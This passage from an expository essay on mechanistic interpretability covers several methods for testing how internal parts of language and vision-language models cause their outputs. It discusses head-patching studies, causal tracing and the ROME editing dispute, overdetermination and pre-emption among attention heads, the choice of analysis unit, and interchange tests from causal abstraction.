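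*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heads matter beyond the task used to find them. The models saw two sample images with the same pattern, such as small–large–small, and had to choose between two more images, A and B. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the old objects in a different pattern. In Gemma-4-26B, the researchers took prompts where A repeated the pattern and patched in each head's output from prompts where B did. Each head's score is the resulting change in the logit difference between "A" and "B" (A minus B).

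Zeroing the three strongest heads reduced how often the model chose the repeated pattern from 100% to 50%, which is chance level. The same heads were also tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the model infers a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In both Gemma-4-26B and Gemma-4-31B, zeroing each model's three strongest heads lowered the share of correct grid cells more than zeroing three random heads did.

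The correct letter differs between the two kinds of prompts, so a head that only passes on "A" or "B" would get a high score without comparing any patterns. In the two large Gemma models, the strongest heads are close to the last layer, where one might expect such heads. The ARC-AGI-1 result is evidence against this explanation, because the model has to write out a grid in that task rather than a letter. But the random heads used for comparison came from all layers, and heads near the end may matter more for any kind of output.

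| Study | Which share the score relates to | Test of the chosen heads | Control | New data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Explained, not divided by TE | Add their summed outputs | No examples or a few in the prompt | Yes |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | Explained | Set outputs to zero | Heads with scores near zero | Not stated |
| Haputhanthri and colleagues | Explained, not divided by TE | Block attention to the image (in Qwen2.5-VL) | Random and low-scoring heads | Mostly, since the test had 100 examples and the selection 13 images |
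| Minegishi and colleagues | Owed, not divided by TE | Set outputs to zero | Random heads | Yes, for ARC-AGI-1 |

When Minegishi and colleagues let Gemma-4-26B reason in words before answering the pattern questions, it chose the repeated pattern 100% of the time even without its three strongest heads. The heads are therefore necessary for direct answers, but the model can reach the same answer without them by reasoning first, so a developer could not take away this ability by removing the heads.

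### Causal tracing and the editing dispute

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to use mediation scores for control. It introduced causal tracing. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and repeated the noisy run with one internal state restored to its value from the original run. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle", which is Pearl's natural indirect effect with the noisy prompt as the reference input.

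Across about 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the drop. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store facts. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one such layer so that the model gives a new answer.

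If that is right, editing a fact should work best in the layers where its tracing score is high. Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by tracing facts in GPT-J and then editing them in different layers. Success depended strongly on which layer they edited, but knowing the fact's tracing score in that layer barely improved predictions of success. They also tried other kinds of edits, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. The scores helped predict success for one of these kinds, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

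A common reply is that locating a fact and editing it are different problems. Tracing is meant to find the states that carry the fact in the existing network, while editing requires a place where a new value will override the old one. For example, layer 15 might add 3 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit to layer 5 that adds 6 to the logit of "Paris" could still change the answer, even if layer 5 had nothing to do with the original fact, because the residual stream carries the addition forward.

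I find this reply convincing, but it also means that a successful edit isn't evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. The same caution applies to attention heads. Kadem and Zheng cite interventions on heads that suppress toxic outputs as proof that interpretability has practical value. Such control can be valuable even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

Later work suggests that where a model is edited matters more under stricter tests of success. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), by Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and colleagues, compared ways of choosing which components to edit. Edits to the components that look up facts had fewer side effects than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. They also held up better across question formats and when the researchers tried to retrain the old facts. A test that only checks whether the answer to the original question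 changed may therefore miss these benefits.

### Causes that single-head tests miss

Patching counts a head as a cause if changing its output would have changed the outcome. Philosophers know cases where this test fails. In overdetermination, two stones hit a window at once, each hard enough to break it, so the window would still have broken if either one had missed. In pre-emption, one stone breaks the window and a second flies through the empty frame. The first stone caused the break, but the window would have broken without it. Aaron Mueller warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that researchers who rely on such tests can miss causes in neural networks.

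Both cases can arise when two heads form an OR. In overdetermination, both heads output 1 on the changed input. In pre-emption, head A outputs 1 and head B stays silent, but B would output 1 if A did not. The effects are:

| Case | Head | Restoring it alone | Corrupting it alone | Corrupting both heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overdetermination | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
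| Pre-emption | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pre-emption | B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Corrupting single heads finds none of them, and restoring misses the pre-empted head. A score of zero is correct for explaining this answer, because the pre-empted head did not help to produce it. But someone who wants to prevent the answer has to remove that head as well. The backup heads in GPT-2 show that pre-emption happens in trained models.

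Mueller also warns that effects do not always carry through a chain. Suppose a change in the input changes head A's output from 0 to 1, which changes head B's output from 1 to −1, and a later component squares B's output. Head A has no effect on the answer, because the square is 1 either way. But patching A changes B, and zeroing B changes the answer, so a researcher who ran only these two tests could wrongly conclude that A affects the answer through B. Patching the whole path avoids this mistake.

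### Is a head the right unit?

A head can also serve several functions, and zeroing it removes all of them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that 20 of the 50 highest-scoring heads for recognising objects in LLaVA-7B were also among the top 50 for locating them. The model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 50 would typically share only two or three. Zeroing the recognition heads also made the model worse at locating objects. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model identifies an object before locating it. They may be right, but the shared heads could account for some of the damage.

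*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Aaron Mueller, Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), discusses the choice of unit and argues that it should depend on the goal of the study. The main options are:

| Unit | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | The architecture defines it, and there are few enough to test each one | It may have several functions |
| Neuron | It is small and needs no training to find | There are many, and one neuron often responds to unrelated things |
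| Direction in a vector | It can isolate one piece of information | Researchers must search for it, and may find one the network doesn't normally use |
| Learned feature | It can separate functions that share a head or neuron | It depends on a second network that describes the first imperfectly |

Researchers usually obtain learned features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

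$$o = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, and $\varepsilon$ is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Changing feature $i$ from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ adds $(f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$ to the vector and leaves the head's other features unchanged. But if part of the effect passes through $\varepsilon$, the analysis won't attribute that part to any feature.

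Units smaller than heads allow more precise control, but there are more of them to search, which raises the risk of chance findings. It is reasonable to start with heads and then look inside the few that matter.

### What does the head represent?

A mediation score shows that an effect passes through a head, but not what information the head carries. Atticus Geiger and colleagues address this with causal abstraction. The researcher first writes a simple algorithm that the network might implement and proposes where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. In an interchange test, the researcher then copies a stored value from one run into another and compares the result with the algorithm's prediction.

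A network that adds three numbers outputs 6 when given 1, 2 and 3, and 15 when given 4, 5 and 6. To test whether a certain head carries the sum of the first two numbers, we can copy its output from the second run into the first. The network should then output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the hypothesis is right, or 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the head carries only the first number. The head's explained share would be 6/9 = 67% in the first case and 3/9 = 33% in the second. Either score would make the head look important, but to identify what it carries we have to compare the output with the predicted 12 or 9.

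Researchers have to choose inputs for which the two hypotheses predict different outputs. If the second run used 4, 2 and 6, both would predict 9 and the test could not distinguish them. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the fraction on which the network's output matches the prediction.

Such a test could settle what the heads in Gemma-4 carry. If the prompts that Minegishi and colleagues compared differ only in the order of images A and B, the pattern in the samples is the same in both. A head that carried only this pattern would then have the same output in both runs and get a score of zero. A better test would use two prompts with different patterns but the same correct letter:

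- In the prompt being run, the samples show small–large–small. Image A repeats this pattern, and image B shows large–large–small.
- In the other prompt, the samples show large–large–small, and image A repeats that pattern.

The right answer is "A" in both prompts. Copying the head's output from the other prompt should leave the answer at "A" if the head carries the letter, and change it to "B" if the head carries the pattern.

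Haputhanthri and colleagues came close to an interchange test when they swapped the attention maps of two objects. The model wrote the earlier object's coordinates second, then continued from the furthest object it had already counted. This is evidence against the hypothesis that the attention map alone records the model's place in the count. The search heads therefore influence which object comes next, but the record of what has been counted must be somewhere else.

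Interchange tests can also be too easy to pass if researchers are free to choose how the network encodes each variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible encoding can match any network to any algorithm. They even got perfect interchange scores for the indirect-object task from randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task. Copying a head's whole output requires no fitted encoding, so a hypothesis that passes this version of the test could have failed it.
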